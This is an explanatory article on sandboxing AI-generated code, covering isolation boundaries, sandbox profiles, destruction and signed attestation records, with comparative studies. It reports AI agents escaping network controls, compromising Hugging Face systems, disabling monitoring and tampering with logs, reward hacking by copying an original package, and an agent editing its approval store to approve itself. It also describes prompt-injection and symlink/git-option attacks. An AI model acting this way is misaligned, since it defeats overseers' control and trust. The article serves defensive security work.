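# Sandboxing AI-Generated Code: Isolated Execution, State Capture, Destruction and Attestation

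## What the cell, its controller and its record are for

Sandboxing AI-generated code means running a program that an AI system has written in an isolated environment, where the program can use only the files, network destinations and computing power that someone has allowed. People do this with single scripts and with AI agents, which are models that work through longer tasks by running commands and reading the results. In more careful versions, the environment lasts only as long as the job, and a signed record of the run is kept afterward.

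An execution cell is an isolated environment that runs a single piece of generated code, or a single agent session, before being destroyed. The controller is trusted software outside the cell. It creates the cell, enforces its limits, copies out whatever may matter later, destroys the cell and issues an attestation record. The limits come from a sandbox profile, a written list of what the code may use. The attestation record is a signed statement that links the code, the profile, the environment, the inputs and outputs, and how the run ended.

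The cell limits the damage that AI-generated code can do. The controller must sit outside the cell so that the code can't edit its own limits. The record is needed because nobody can examine the cell after it has been destroyed.

AI Engineer's *Sandboxes and Execution Isolation*, a technical chapter for developers, treats a sandbox as an enforceable contract around one execution. The contract specifies what the code may observe, use up and affect, which components enforce those limits, and what could happen if one of those components fails. Sandboxing does not make the code itself safe, and code that keeps to the contract can still produce wrong results.

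### Why the code counts as untrusted

A program written by a language model does nothing until other software runs it, but a careless developer may run it with access to every password and file on the machine. The code gets whatever privileges the developer gives it, as Agrawal (2026) told an audience of software engineers in *Why, and how you need to sandbox AI-Generated Code?*. Calling the code "untrusted" is a decision about how to handle it, not a judgement of its author. AI Engineer puts generated code in the same class as downloaded libraries, user-submitted programs and ordinary buggy software.

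The code may simply be wrong. *SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) lists bugs and security flaws that a reader would not spot at once. Other mistakes are more obvious. OpenAI replayed some of its internal deployments under new monitoring and described a model that ran `kill -9 -1`, a command to end every process within its reach, after its shell commands had all hung. OpenAI judged this low-severity, but it might have been more serious on a machine running other people's work.

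A third party may also have influenced the code. A model that reads web pages, emails or files may follow instructions that a stranger has hidden in them when it writes its program, which is called prompt injection. Rabin and colleagues describe a slower route, in which a malicious developer trains a model to insert harmful code into its answers. Screening offers limited protection. NVIDIA, discussing a library that executes generated code, noted that attackers can keep rewriting their input until it evades a filter. The library's maintainers later added a check by a language model, which NVIDIA considered open to bypass as well. NVIDIA concluded that only sandboxing the execution gives a reliable boundary. After the events of 2026, "reliable" seems a little strong, but sandboxing is still more reliable than filtering.

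A model may also pursue a goal nobody gave it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that was told to recreate a software package. The agent got hold of the original, copied it into its submission and collected a high reward. Researchers call this reward hacking. A mismatch between what the developers rewarded and what they wanted is enough to cause it, even without malice. Training can reduce the mismatch. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), a design for containing rogue agents, accepts that alignment training and injection detectors lower the risk, but finds that they provide no deterministic guarantee. It therefore treats the agent as potentially malicious and enforces the rules outside the agent.

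How strong a cell has to be depends on why the code might do harm. Unlike a bug, an attacker's code searches the boundary for gaps, and code from a capable model that is stuck on its task may do the same. Nobody can reliably tell from the program text which kind they have, so it is sensible to build for the worst of them, at least where the cell has anything valuable near it.

### The incidents of 2026

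In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with reduced safeguards. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An investigation by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated with one another although OpenAI meant to keep them apart, and that 700 of these later joined the attack. OpenAI also described separate incidents involving its models that month at the UK AI Security Institute and the testing firm Irregular. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". It delayed its frontier training runs, began building more isolated sandboxes for model-written code, restricted internet access and extended its monitoring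 of models' reasoning. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reported that these upgrades proved insufficient. In September a research model again gained limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. During the pause, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their own environments and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. Training resumed with internet access barred, in what OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* calls an "offline world".

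Abdollahi and colleagues report that follow-up audits found some agents had concealed their actions by disabling monitoring and tampering with logs. A log is poor evidence if the code it records can rewrite it. A compromise domain is the set of components an attacker controls after taking over one of them. If the controller and its logs share a compromise domain with the generated code, an attacker who takes over the cell also controls the record.

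Even good evidence is useful only if someone reads it and understands what it means. An internal team at OpenAI had noticed disallowed internet access in late May, but its significance was not apparent to the leaders who handled an outage in early July. During the September pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). That documentation would be much larger than the record of one cell, but it would presumably have to rest on such records.

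### Some terms

A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls memory, files, devices and the network for every other program. A program makes a system call when it asks the kernel to do something it cannot do alone, such as open a file or send data.

A container is a group of ordinary running programs that use the host's kernel but have a restricted view of the machine. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and a layer of software mediates its access to the real hardware. Either can serve as a cell, but calling something a container or a virtual machine guarantees little about how well it isolates code. Rabin and colleagues cite an industry survey in which 76% of containers under Docker, a widely used container system, ran with elevated privileges. They had also seen researchers run generated code directly on a personal laptop with few or no protections.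 They wrote 51 tests by hand that imitate hostile code and ran them on a container set-up already in use for assessing models, which mostly withstood them. The tests did find exposed environment variables (settings that a program inherits, which can include secrets), and the team then reviewed the configuration.

The record relies on hashes, digital signatures and nonces. A hash is a short value calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different hash. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. It shows whose key signed the message and that the message has not changed since, but not whether the message is true. A nonce is a fresh random value that the party checking the evidence (the verifier) supplies so that nobody can pass off old evidence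 as new.

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a processor feature that shields a program or a whole virtual machine from the computer hosting it, and can sign a statement of what software it loaded. Remote attestation lets a verifier check that statement from a distance. The verifier sends a nonce, and the TEE returns a signed message containing the nonce and a measurement, which is a hash of the loaded software and configuration. The verifier then compares the measurement with the one it expected. Abdollahi and colleagues note that a match does not prove that an agent is honest, or that nobody has compromised the software since it loaded.

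### One run, from profile to later check

Suppose a user gives an AI system a file of sales figures and asks for a summary. The model writes a short program that reads `sales.csv` and writes `summary.json`. AI Engineer uses nearly the same example to show how much a small program can affect. Installing a package can run other code before the program starts. Inherited credentials let the program call remote services, and a shared folder with write access lets it change real files.

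So the life of the cell begins with a profile, which a person or a standing rule fixes before the program runs:

```
read:       sales.csv
write:      summary.json
processors: 1
memory:     512 MB
time:       60 seconds
network:    none
```

A full profile goes further, down to system calls and credentials, but these few lines already rule out most of the trouble above.

Next the controller checks that the request is well formed and that this user may make it. AI Engineer warns against treating either check as a substitute for isolation, because a permitted request can still produce a program that misbehaves. The controller then hashes the program and `sales.csv` so that the record can later identify their exact bytes. It creates the cell, applies every limit, and only then starts the program. The Open Container Initiative, which publishes container standards, separates "create" from "start"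 for this reason. If a limit fails to apply, creation must fail too, because the cell would otherwise look normal but be weaker than its profile specifies.

As the program runs, it makes system calls, which the boundary around the cell allows or refuses. The program can open `sales.csv` but cannot connect to a server. The controller logs events and ends the program if it is still running at 60 seconds.

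Capture comes next. It must happen before destruction, because anything left in the cell's own storage will be lost. The controller checks that `summary.json` is an ordinary file of reasonable size in the expected place, then copies it out. It may also save event logs or a checkpoint (a copy of the cell's files, memory or both), which someone could use to examine or restart the cell.

The controller destroys the cell by ending every process in it, revoking its access, and removing its storage and keys. It should remove only what it made for this cell, so the user's own copy of `sales.csv` stays where it was. Anything from the run that survives this step, such as a temporary file on a shared disk, is called residue.

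The controller then signs the record, which holds hashes of the program, profile, input and output along with a note of how the run ended. It signs last because the record has to include that note.

Months later an auditor may have only `summary.json` and the record. The auditor hashes the file, compares the result with the hash in the record, and checks the record's signature with the controller's public key. If both checks pass, this is the file the controller captured from that run, provided the controller was working properly and nobody had stolen its key. The figures in the file could still be wrong, because the output of a program that adds up the wrong column would also pass both checks.

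### What real systems call these parts

The terms "execution cell", "controller" and "attestation record" are not standardised, and existing systems use others. OpenAI calls its isolated virtual computers in the cloud "sandboxes". OpenShell, NVIDIA's runtime for AI agents, divides the controller's work among several programs. Users interact with a gateway, a compute driver sets up the sandbox and its supervisor, and the supervisor checks each outgoing connection against the policy while the agent runs. Abdollahi and colleagues adapted OpenShell for *Airlock*, moving the supervisor into a separate virtual machine protected by a TEE, or "confidential VM".

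| Term | In AI Engineer | In OpenShell and *Airlock* |
|---|---|---|
| Execution cell | sandbox, environment | sandbox; in *Airlock*, the workload confidential VM around it |
| Controller | execution broker, supervisor | gateway, supervisor and compute driver together |
| Sandbox profile | contract (wider: it also covers the trusted components and remaining assumptions) | network policy, file-system policy, and the credentials the user provides |
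| Attestation record | audit receipt | no single equivalent: an audit log and an attestation token |
| Nonce | no equivalent term | challenge |

Some of the matches are only approximate. *Airlock*'s audit log covers the file and network operations the agent requested, and its attestation token covers the virtual machine's software and configuration. An attestation record in the sense above would have to bind both kinds of information to one run and its outputs.

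"Broker" is the term most likely to mislead, because designs use it for different things. AI Engineer uses it for the trusted software that creates and destroys the environment. In OpenShell, the broker is a small process inside the sandbox, next to the agent, and Abdollahi and colleagues assume that an attacker may control it. When comparing two designs, it is safer to check which side of the sandbox boundary a component is on before relying on its name.

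## The isolation boundary around the code

The isolation boundary is whatever stands between the generated code's system calls and the host's kernel. *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (shayon.dev, 2026) points out that containers, WebAssembly modules and microVMs (small virtual machines that start quickly) have different boundaries and fail in different ways, though people describe them all as "isolated".

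Following one request shows the difference most clearly. When the program from the sales example tries to open `sales.csv`, some component has to allow or refuse the request. The boundaries below are ordered roughly from fewest to most obstacles between the code and the host.

### Restrictions on an ordinary process

The lightest sandbox is an ordinary process on the host with rules restricting what it can do. On Linux, these rules usually come from seccomp, a kernel feature that filters system calls by type, and Landlock, another that limits which files and directories a process may use.

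When the program calls `openat`, the Linux system call for opening a file, the seccomp filter runs first. It can identify the call but not the file, because the file name is in the program's memory and the filter receives only its address. If the filter lets the call through, the kernel looks up the path and Landlock checks it against rules set before the program started. Here the rules allow access to `sales.csv`, so the kernel opens it, but a call to open the developer's private key fails with a permission error.

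A supervisor program can't safely decide whether to allow file access by checking the file name, because another thread of the sandboxed program can change the name after the check and before the kernel reads it again. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), a Linux sandbox for agents, therefore leaves decisions about paths to Landlock. Its supervisor handles checks that depend on run-time information, such as a connection's actual destination address. The supervisor copies the address, checks the copy, and uses that copy to make the connection itself. Sandlock also refuses to run on kernels older than Linux 6.12, which lack some of the Landlock features it needs, because running without them would provide a weaker sandbox that looked the same.

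The macOS equivalent is Seatbelt, which has the kernel check each request against a written policy. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) classes the sandboxes built into Claude Code, Codex and other coding agents among those that don't use a separate kernel.

All of these require trust in the whole host kernel, which enforces the rules and carries out every call they permit. Wang and Zheng also trust the supervisor and the agent software around it, and they put kernel vulnerabilities outside their threat model. Their memory limit is weaker than the kernel's because the supervisor counts the memory a program asks for and can miss some kinds of memory growth. They consider this limit good enough for buggy code but not for code that tries to exhaust the machine's memory.

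### Containers

In a container, the `openat` call still goes directly to the host's kernel, as Docker explains, but the kernel looks for `sales.csv` in the container's own file tree. Unless someone has mounted the developer's home directory into the container, that tree doesn't contain the developer's private key, so a request for it normally fails.

A container again requires trust in the host kernel, as well as in the runtime that builds the container's view of the system (usually runc) and whoever configured it. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes a system for running agents, warns that "a kernel bug in one container is a bug in all of them". Researchers have already measured AI models escaping from containers that had configuration mistakes or known vulnerabilities.

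A container isn't obviously a stronger boundary than a tight Landlock policy. Docker's default seccomp filter is permissive. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, counted 361 system calls that it allows unconditionally.

### WebAssembly

WebAssembly is a compact instruction format that a runtime translates and executes. Its instructions can calculate and use a block of memory that the runtime sets aside, but none of them makes a system call. By default, a module has no access to files, the network or the operating system (tianpan.co, 2026). It can open a file only by calling a function that the host supplied when loading it. If that function is limited to a single folder, the runtime checks that `sales.csv` is in the folder and then makes the system call itself.

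Isolation here depends mainly on the runtime. A bug in its translator could let a module write outside its own memory, and a carelessly written host function could expose more than intended. An attacker who breaks out of the runtime can run code in an ordinary host process, so it makes sense to restrict that process as well.

WebAssembly is probably less popular for generated code because it can't run everything. Running Python requires Pyodide, a version of the standard interpreter compiled to WebAssembly. Pyodide works but is slow to load the first time.

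### A kernel in user space

gVisor, which Google develops, puts a substitute kernel between the program and the real one. The substitute, the Sentry, is an ordinary program that reimplements a large part of Linux. gVisor intercepts the `openat` call, and the Sentry looks up `sales.csv` in its own version of the file tree and allows or refuses the request. When it needs the real disk, it makes a narrower call to the host.

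A seccomp filter confines the Sentry too, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that it permits 84 system calls. An attacker would normally need one flaw to take over the Sentry and another to reach the host using only those calls. The host kernel matters less to security than it does for a container, but the Sentry's correctness becomes critical, as Pillar Security points out.

gVisor has been around for a while in this role. OpenAI used it in 2021 to run model-written programs against unit tests, on the grounds that such programs might have unknown intent, as Rabin and colleagues recount. That was long before models could work for hours as agents, and it isn't evidence of what OpenAI runs today.

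The extra layer slows code somewhat. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes agents deployed in healthcare, reports 2 to 5 milliseconds of extra delay for each new network connection and 20 to 40% overhead on sequential file reads. The slowdown hardly matters for an agent that waits 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for each answer from its model, but it would be more noticeable in a program that reads through a very large `sales.csv`. Some software also fails because the Sentry does not implement every Linux system call.

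### MicroVMs

In a microVM, the `openat` call goes to the virtual machine's own Linux kernel, the guest kernel, which finds `sales.csv` on its virtual disk. That disk is usually a large file on the host. A host program called the virtual machine monitor, such as Firecracker, reads blocks from that file when the guest needs them.

The host therefore receives a request for bytes at some position in the disk file, without the name `sales.csv`. It has little left to refuse, because the controller already determined which files the code could read when it put `sales.csv` on the disk and left the private key off.

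Sharing a host folder with the guest changes this, because a program on the host then has to answer requests for named files. Prasakis's SideKernel, a microVM sandbox for coding agents on Macs, shares the developer's current folder by default. Prasakis accepts that the agent may read, edit or destroy anything in that folder.

To escape, hostile code would usually take over the guest kernel, which may not be hard, and then exploit a flaw in the monitor or in the part of the host kernel that runs virtual machines. Isolation therefore depends on those two components and the processor's virtualization features. Firecracker keeps the monitor small by emulating only a few devices. *Tracekit Box* adopted it as the strongest isolation that still started fast enough to give every job its own machine.

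Docker adopted microVMs because coding agents often need to build and run their own containers, which requires a Docker daemon, the background program that manages containers. Running the daemon inside a container means either weakening the outer container or adding complications that an attacker can exploit.

The host can still inspect code running in a microVM. If the host is not trusted, the cell needs a confidential virtual machine, as in the *Airlock* design by Abdollahi and colleagues.

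### Start-up time and memory

| Boundary | Approximate start-up time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Process with Sandlock | 6 ms | Wang and Zheng, May 2026 |
| Process with Bubblewrap or Firejail, two Linux sandboxing tools | 30 ms | Wang and Zheng, May 2026 |
| Container | 300 ms (Docker without administrator rights) | Wang and Zheng, May 2026 |
| Container | 90 ms (Daytona) | Pillar Security, undated |
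| WebAssembly | under 1 ms, but more for Python | tianpan.co, March 2026 |
| gVisor | 200 ms | Wang and Zheng, May 2026 |
| Firecracker | 100 ms | Wang and Zheng, May 2026 |
| Firecracker | 150 ms (E2B) | Pillar Security, undated |
| Firecracker | low hundreds of ms | *Tracekit Box*, October 2026 |

These are round figures from different machines, and people don't agree on when a sandbox counts as started, so small differences between the rows mean little. But Docker is slower than Firecracker in Wang and Zheng's comparison, which suggests that a separate kernel does not necessarily make a sandbox slower to start.

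Startup time matters most when cells start often. An agent may run dozens of short commands a minute, and if each one starts a new cell, a developer waiting for the agent will notice a delay of a few hundred milliseconds per command. If one cell lasts for a whole session, the delay happens only once.

For many programs, loading packages takes much longer than setting up the isolation boundary. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) timed a container that needed three common Python packages: pandas, PyTorch and NLTK. With nothing stored locally and a 1 Gbit/s connection, the container took 17.4 seconds to become ready, including 15.0 seconds to download and unpack the layer with the packages. Installing them in advance helps, but importing a single package from disk still took 2.74 to 7.28 seconds when Python had to compile it first, and 1.00 to 2.80 seconds when it did not. Restoring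 a saved copy of a process that had already imported the package took less than half a second.

Developers can't always prepare the right packages in advance. In 30.8% of the 6,833 agent sessions that Sivaraman and colleagues studied, the agent imported new packages after its first turn. Choosing a weaker isolation boundary to save 100 milliseconds is probably the wrong way to save time.

Memory is harder to compare. A process or container uses the host's kernel, while each microVM needs memory for its own. Two of the microVM products that Andronchik and Lokhmakov examined in May 2026 gave the guest roughly half a gigabyte by default, and a third gave it more than 18 gigabytes. These allowances cover everything in the guest, including the program, so they don't show how much memory the boundary itself uses.

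### What five engines exposed

Andronchik and Lokhmakov's study is the most detailed comparison of these boundaries in products for running AI-generated code. They installed five products on one physical server with default settings. They assumed the user runs untrusted code on their own trusted machine. They left out attacks between customers who share a machine and side channels, where code infers secrets from things like timing.

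To measure attack surface, they recorded the system calls that each product's runtime made on the host while the sandbox ran a trivial command and then a Python script using pandas and NumPy. To measure leakage, they made 28 checks in each sandbox for details that should have stayed on the host. They also collected publicly catalogued security flaws (CVEs) for the 24 months to 20 May 2026, and checked the age of the engine version each product installed.

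| Product and engine | Kind | Distinct host system calls, Python script | Leaks in 28 checks | CVEs, with escape-type in brackets | Engine version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arrakis (Cloud Hypervisor) | microVM | 8 | 1 | 2 (1) | unchanged for at least 471 days |
| e2b (Firecracker) | microVM | 13 | 0 | 2 (2) | unchanged for 399 days if self-hosted |
| microsandbox (libkrun) | microVM | 25 | 0 | 0 | updated every 1 to 3 months |
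| gVisor | user-space kernel | 41 | 2 | 3 (0) | current |
| Daytona (runc) | container | 62 | 10 | 4 (4) | current |

The first two measurements largely match what the designs would predict. MicroVMs made the fewest kinds of host system call and leaked almost nothing about the host. gVisor revealed the host's total memory and the model name stored in its firmware. Daytona revealed the serial numbers of the host's disks, which would let hostile code recognise the same machine later.

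In another test of attack surface, Andronchik and Lokhmakov tried 14 operations from inside each sandbox that past exploits have relied on, and counted how many reached working code. The count was 5 for gVisor, 7 for e2b, 11 each for microsandbox and Daytona, and 12 for arrakis. These counts are hard to compare because the working code is generally in the host's kernel in Daytona, but in the guest's kernel in a microVM such as microsandbox. An exploit against the guest kernel still leaves the attacker inside the virtual machine, so Daytona's 11 is more worrying than microsandbox's. One arrakis result does matter for the host, because an ordinary program in the guest could use the interface for starting further virtual machines, which exposes more of the host's virtualization code.

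Daytona's result also reflects its developers' choice to start each container in Docker's privileged mode, which turns off the default seccomp filter and several other protections. A well-configured container should do better, but many containers run with elevated privileges, so Daytona may not be unusual. According to Prasakis, Daytona has since moved its code to private repositories, so these results describe the open version from before June 2026.

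The vulnerability counts do not fit this order. Before 2026 the researchers had recorded no published escape from Firecracker's virtual machine. Two escape-type flaws then appeared within months, one in the monitor's device code and the other in the tool that confines the monitor. Both crossed the isolation boundary, though neither came with a demonstrated takeover of a host. All four runc flaws were escape-type, and gVisor had none in the period.

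Counts this small are weak evidence about quality, because they also depend on how hard people have looked. Libkrun's count is zero, for example, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no public fuzzing of it (automated testing with large numbers of unusual inputs) and no academic study, so they treated its safety as unmeasured and left it out of the ranking on this point. They found no fuzzer in Firecracker's public code either, though Amazon may well run one privately. Cloud Hypervisor has 18 fuzzing programs, but its automatic checks only compile them. One of them covers the disk code where an outside auditor found a serious escape-type flaw by hand in 2026. gVisor was the only one of the five engines with continuous fuzzing and a public page of results.

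Patch speed is probably the most useful measure for someone choosing a product. The developers of Firecracker, Cloud Hypervisor and runc released the fix for each recent flaw on the day they announced it. gVisor's developers tend to release fixes before announcing the flaws, and four of their fixes came out 165 to 458 days before the corresponding CVE. The long delays were in the products built on these engines. The arrakis developers had stayed on one version through 12 newer releases and missed two serious fixes. People hosting e2b themselves with the default version had gone at least 44 days without the fix for Firecracker's more severe escape-type flaw. The version e2b runs in its own cloud is not public. Daytona, the weakest on most other measures, was up to date.

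Andronchik and Lokhmakov decline to name an overall winner. Only gVisor meets their standard for escape resistance without reservations, but that standard is based partly on a clean recent record and fuzzing. Someone who cares more about a separate kernel could reasonably prefer a microVM with a better update policy. The study didn't test the sandboxes against working exploits, so it doesn't show which is hardest to escape in practice. A second part is meant to cover the products' configuration, including network controls and handling of secrets, but it does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

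Isolation boundaries can be combined. *Sandboxing and AI* (akingscote, 2026), a security engineer's overview, favours gVisor nested within other layers, with monitoring throughout. It suggests that an off-the-shelf sandbox may be enough for a coding agent on a laptop but not for tests of a model's hacking ability.

### Testing a particular set-up

A strong engine can still run with bad settings, which the 51 tests in *SandboxEval* can help find. Of these, 19 look for information, 17 probe what the code can do with files, 8 try to communicate with the outside, and 7 imitate dangerous operations such as filling the disk or shutting down the machine. Rabin and colleagues ran the tests on Dyff's container set-up, which uses gVisor. Dyff is an open-source platform for assessing AI systems.

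Dyff blocked all the code's attempts at external communication and dangerous operations. The code could write only to `/tmp`, which holds temporary files, and `/proc`, which holds information about running processes. Environment variables were exposed, and some contained keys. On a researcher's laptop with no sandbox, every attempt at communication succeeded, as did the attempts to restart or shut down the machine.

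gVisor deserves only part of the credit for this. Dyff also blocks nearly all network traffic, runs the code without administrator rights, limits its use of resources and gives it read-only copies of data. An ordinary container with the same settings would probably have scored about as well, since none of the 51 tests tries to exploit a flaw in the Sentry or the kernel. For the riskier tests the team also checked for permission or tried a harmless substitute. Being able to write random data, for example, stood in for actually filling the disk. A good score is evidence that the settings work as intended, which is worth having, but not that the boundary would hold against a skilled attacker.

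The team also asked three small Code Llama models to write the tests. Together, they produced at least one syntactically valid program for every harmful action, and even the variant trained for safer deployment complied. Most of the programs needed repairs before they would run.

### Getting people to use a sandbox

None of this helps the many developers who run the agent directly on a laptop. Prasakis surveyed 80 people, of whom 68 used AI coding agents. Of those 68, 26 (38%) currently ran them in a sandbox and 35 had never done so, including 21 who had never considered it. Many respondents worked in security, so Prasakis expects sandbox use to be lower among developers in general.

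The 33 current and former sandbox users complained most about having to set up their tools and logins again, about networking, and about sharing files with the host. Prasakis built SideKernel to address these complaints and wrote 23 tests that check whether a sandbox has a built-in way to, for example, paste an image, open a network port while running, or keep installed packages after a restart.

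| Sandbox | File sharing (of 9) | Networking (of 5) | Set-up (of 9) | Total (of 23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docker Sandboxes | 6 | 5 | 8 | 19 |
| SideKernel | 8 | 3 | 8 | 19 |
| Microsandbox | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Shuru | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| SmolVM | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

A sixth candidate, VibeBox, failed to install. Prasakis acknowledges the main problem with the comparison, which is that SideKernel's developer designed the tests and did the scoring. Every test also counts the same, and a feature passes however awkward it is to use. Three competitors passed one file-sharing test by using commands typed on the host, which the test's written definition rules out. Applying the definition strictly would put SideKernel one point ahead of Docker Sandboxes.

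The tests measure convenience, and some conveniences open a path through the boundary. SideKernel automatically makes any port that opens in the microVM available on the Mac, so a malicious agent could offer the developer a harmful service there. SideKernel can block all internet access except the connection to the model, but unlike the other four, it cannot also allow a chosen list of sites. It has not had a formal security review. Prasakis deliberately accepts some of these risks, which may be right for a developer who would otherwise use no sandbox.

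## The sandbox profile: what the code may touch

An isolation boundary, however strong, enforces only the limits that someone has written down. The sandbox profile must specify which files the code may read and write, which network destinations it may contact, which system calls it may make and whether it may start other programs. It must also specify which credentials the code receives, how much processor power, memory and time it may use, and what may leave the sandbox at the end.

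### A full profile for the sales program

The short profile for the sales program left out system calls, child processes (programs that the program itself starts), credentials and exports. A fuller version might look like this:

```
read:            /usr, /lib, /work/in
write:           /work/out
network:         none
system calls:    only those on the list "python-basic"
child processes: none
credentials:     none
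processors:      1
memory:          512 MB
time:            60 seconds
export:          /work/out/summary.json, at most 1 MB
anything else:   deny
```

Python and its libraries are in `/usr` and `/lib`, and the controller puts only `sales.csv` in `/work/in`. The program gets a whole folder to write in because creating a file on Linux requires permission on the folder that will hold it. It could create other files there, but only `summary.json` may leave the cell.

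These lines do nothing until the controller turns each of them into a setting that some component enforces:

| Line | Ordinary Linux process | MicroVM |
|---|---|---|
| read, write | Landlock rules for the listed folders | virtual disks that hold only those files, with the input disk read-only |
| network | a network namespace (a private view of the network) with no route out | no virtual network card |
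| system calls | a seccomp filter | a seccomp filter inside the guest |
| child processes | a seccomp filter that refuses calls to create a process | the same filter inside the guest |
| credentials | cleared environment variables and no key files | the same |
| processors | a control group, the Linux feature for capping what a set of processes uses | one virtual processor |
| memory | a control group | 512 MB for the whole guest, including its kernel |
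| time | the controller's timer | the controller's timer |
| export | the controller's check when it copies the file out | the same |

In the microVM, code that takes over the guest kernel can ignore the two filters inside the guest. The limits on disks, network, processors and memory would still hold, because the host enforces them.

If the program needed to reach a website, the network line would list the allowed destinations and a proxy would enforce the list. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* describes this setup in OpenShell, where the sandbox's network leads only to the proxy, so a program can't get around it by ignoring its proxy settings. The proxy checks the destination's host and port and which program is connecting. For web requests, it can also check the method and path, so that a program may fetch data from a service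 but not change anything there.

A proxy can also let code use a credential without having it. NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* describes placeholders that the program puts in its requests where the real key would go. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key only if the request is going to the destination set up for that key.

### Default deny, and why the profile comes first

The last line of the profile, "anything else: deny", is the most important because whoever writes the profile doesn't have to think of everything harmful that the code might try. If they forget to allow something, usually a legitimate program fails, and people notice.

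Existing tools apply this principle unevenly. In OpenShell, code can't reach a folder or network destination that the policy doesn't list. But by default, if the host's kernel lacks Landlock, the sandbox logs a serious warning and starts without the file restrictions. The proxy also defaults to logging violations of rules about web methods and paths while still forwarding the requests. NVIDIA offers stricter settings for both (`hard_requirement` and `enforce`), and someone running hostile code should use them. OpenShell allows system calls by default, blocking 21 outright and some others in certain cases, presumably because it is hard to predict which calls an arbitrary program will need.

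The controller sets the profile before the program starts so that the code can't influence its own limits. The kernel also prevents a process from loosening Landlock rules once they apply to it, so OpenShell locks its file and process settings when it creates a sandbox.

OpenShell's network rules can change during the run. When an agent tries to reach a destination the rules don't allow, OpenShell blocks the request and shows it to a person, who can approve it. The approved destination then stays open for as long as the sandbox exists. This is convenient for exploratory work, but it means no single profile describes the whole session. A record would have to identify every version of the profile and when each took effect.

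### One form and one hash

A record can name a profile by its hash, but two files with the same settings in a different order have different hashes. The controller therefore converts the profile to a canonical form, which is a single agreed way of writing it, before hashing it. StellaOps' *Determinism Specification*, from a software-security project, does this with a published standard for JSON, a common text format for settings. The standard sorts the names of the settings and removes optional spaces. These two lines, for example, both become the second one:

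```
{ "network": "none", "memory_mb": 512 }
{"memory_mb":512,"network":"none"}
```

OpenShell has a similar problem because it stores network rules in a structure with no fixed order, so encoding the same policy twice can produce different bytes. According to OpenShell's *Policy Language*, the software solves this by computing a SHA-256 hash from the version number and the file and process settings, followed by the network rules sorted by name. If a user submits an unchanged policy again, the hash matches and OpenShell does not create a new version.

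Sorting a profile's rules before hashing it is safe only where their order has no effect. In some profile languages the first matching rule applies, so an exception has to come before the general rule. Sorting those rules could give the same hash to two profiles that permit different things.

The sales profile refers to a list called "python-basic". If the hash covers only that name, someone could change the list without changing the hash, so the controller should put the full list into the profile before hashing it. Even then, the hash identifies only the requested limits. With OpenShell's default settings, the same policy gives weaker protection on a kernel without Landlock, so a careful record would also note which limits the kernel accepted.

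### Names and the things they name

A profile refers to `sales.csv` by name, but the kernel opens whatever file the name leads to at that moment. If someone replaces `sales.csv` with a symbolic link (a small file that redirects to another) to a private key, a check that looks only at the name will pass, and the program will read the key.

*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) traces many attacks on coding agents to this gap. Six assistants, for example, wrote to what looked like a project file but was a link into the user's home directory. Their approval prompts showed the link's name. The gap also affects commands. One agent could run `git show` freely because that command normally just displays information. An attacker used one of the command's options to overwrite git's configuration, and the next routine `git diff` ran a program of the attacker's choice.

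Commey's system, Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), runs one cell and one broker for each agent session. Unlike OpenShell's broker, this one is trusted and sits outside the cell. The cell's profile denies access by default. The agent can load its own software, read its own signing key, and connect to the broker. It can't start another program, open a network connection, or read the contents of its own project folder, so it has to ask the broker for everything.

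Suppose the agent asks to read `config.txt`, which is a link to `.env`, a file where developers often keep passwords. The broker checks that the request's signature is valid and that the request is not a replay of an old one. It then follows the link and applies the rule for `.env`, which requires a person's approval. The reviewer sees a request to read `.env`. After approval, the broker resolves the name again and confirms that it still leads to the approved file. It then follows the path one folder at a time, refusing any link on the way, and checks the file's identity number before reading. The approval works once, for that cell and that exact request, and expires after ten minutes.

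When a request starts a program, checking the command is not enough, because a Python script can do almost anything. The broker therefore runs each program in another sandbox, which it generates from the same rules. Inside the project folder, the agent can access any path that matches none of the 26 default rules, so protecting sensitive files depends on the list being complete.

Commey tested ZTAC on a Mac with 74 scripted attacks, including recreations of 10 publicly disclosed incidents. Each test checked whether the attacker had achieved the goal, such as whether a secret had appeared in a server's log. Commey also ran 46 ordinary operations and 7 longer workflows to see how much useful work each set-up allowed.

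| Set-up | Attacks that succeeded | Held for a reviewer | Blocked | Operations completed | Workflows completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access to tools | 74 | 0 | 0 | 46 | 7 |
| List of permitted tools | 66 | 0 | 8 | 46 | 7 |
| The same list plus a sandbox for commands | 56 | 0 | 18 | 46 | 7 |
| ZTAC's broker without the cell | 12 | 13 | 49 | 43 | 4 |
| Full ZTAC | 2 | 14 | 58 | 43 | 4 |

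The setup in the third row imitates the protection in current coding agents. It confines the commands an agent runs but not the agent itself, and lets those commands read any file. The fourth row shows why the broker needs the cell. Without the cell, all 10 attacks that bypassed the broker succeeded, including one in which the agent edited the store of approvals to approve its own request.

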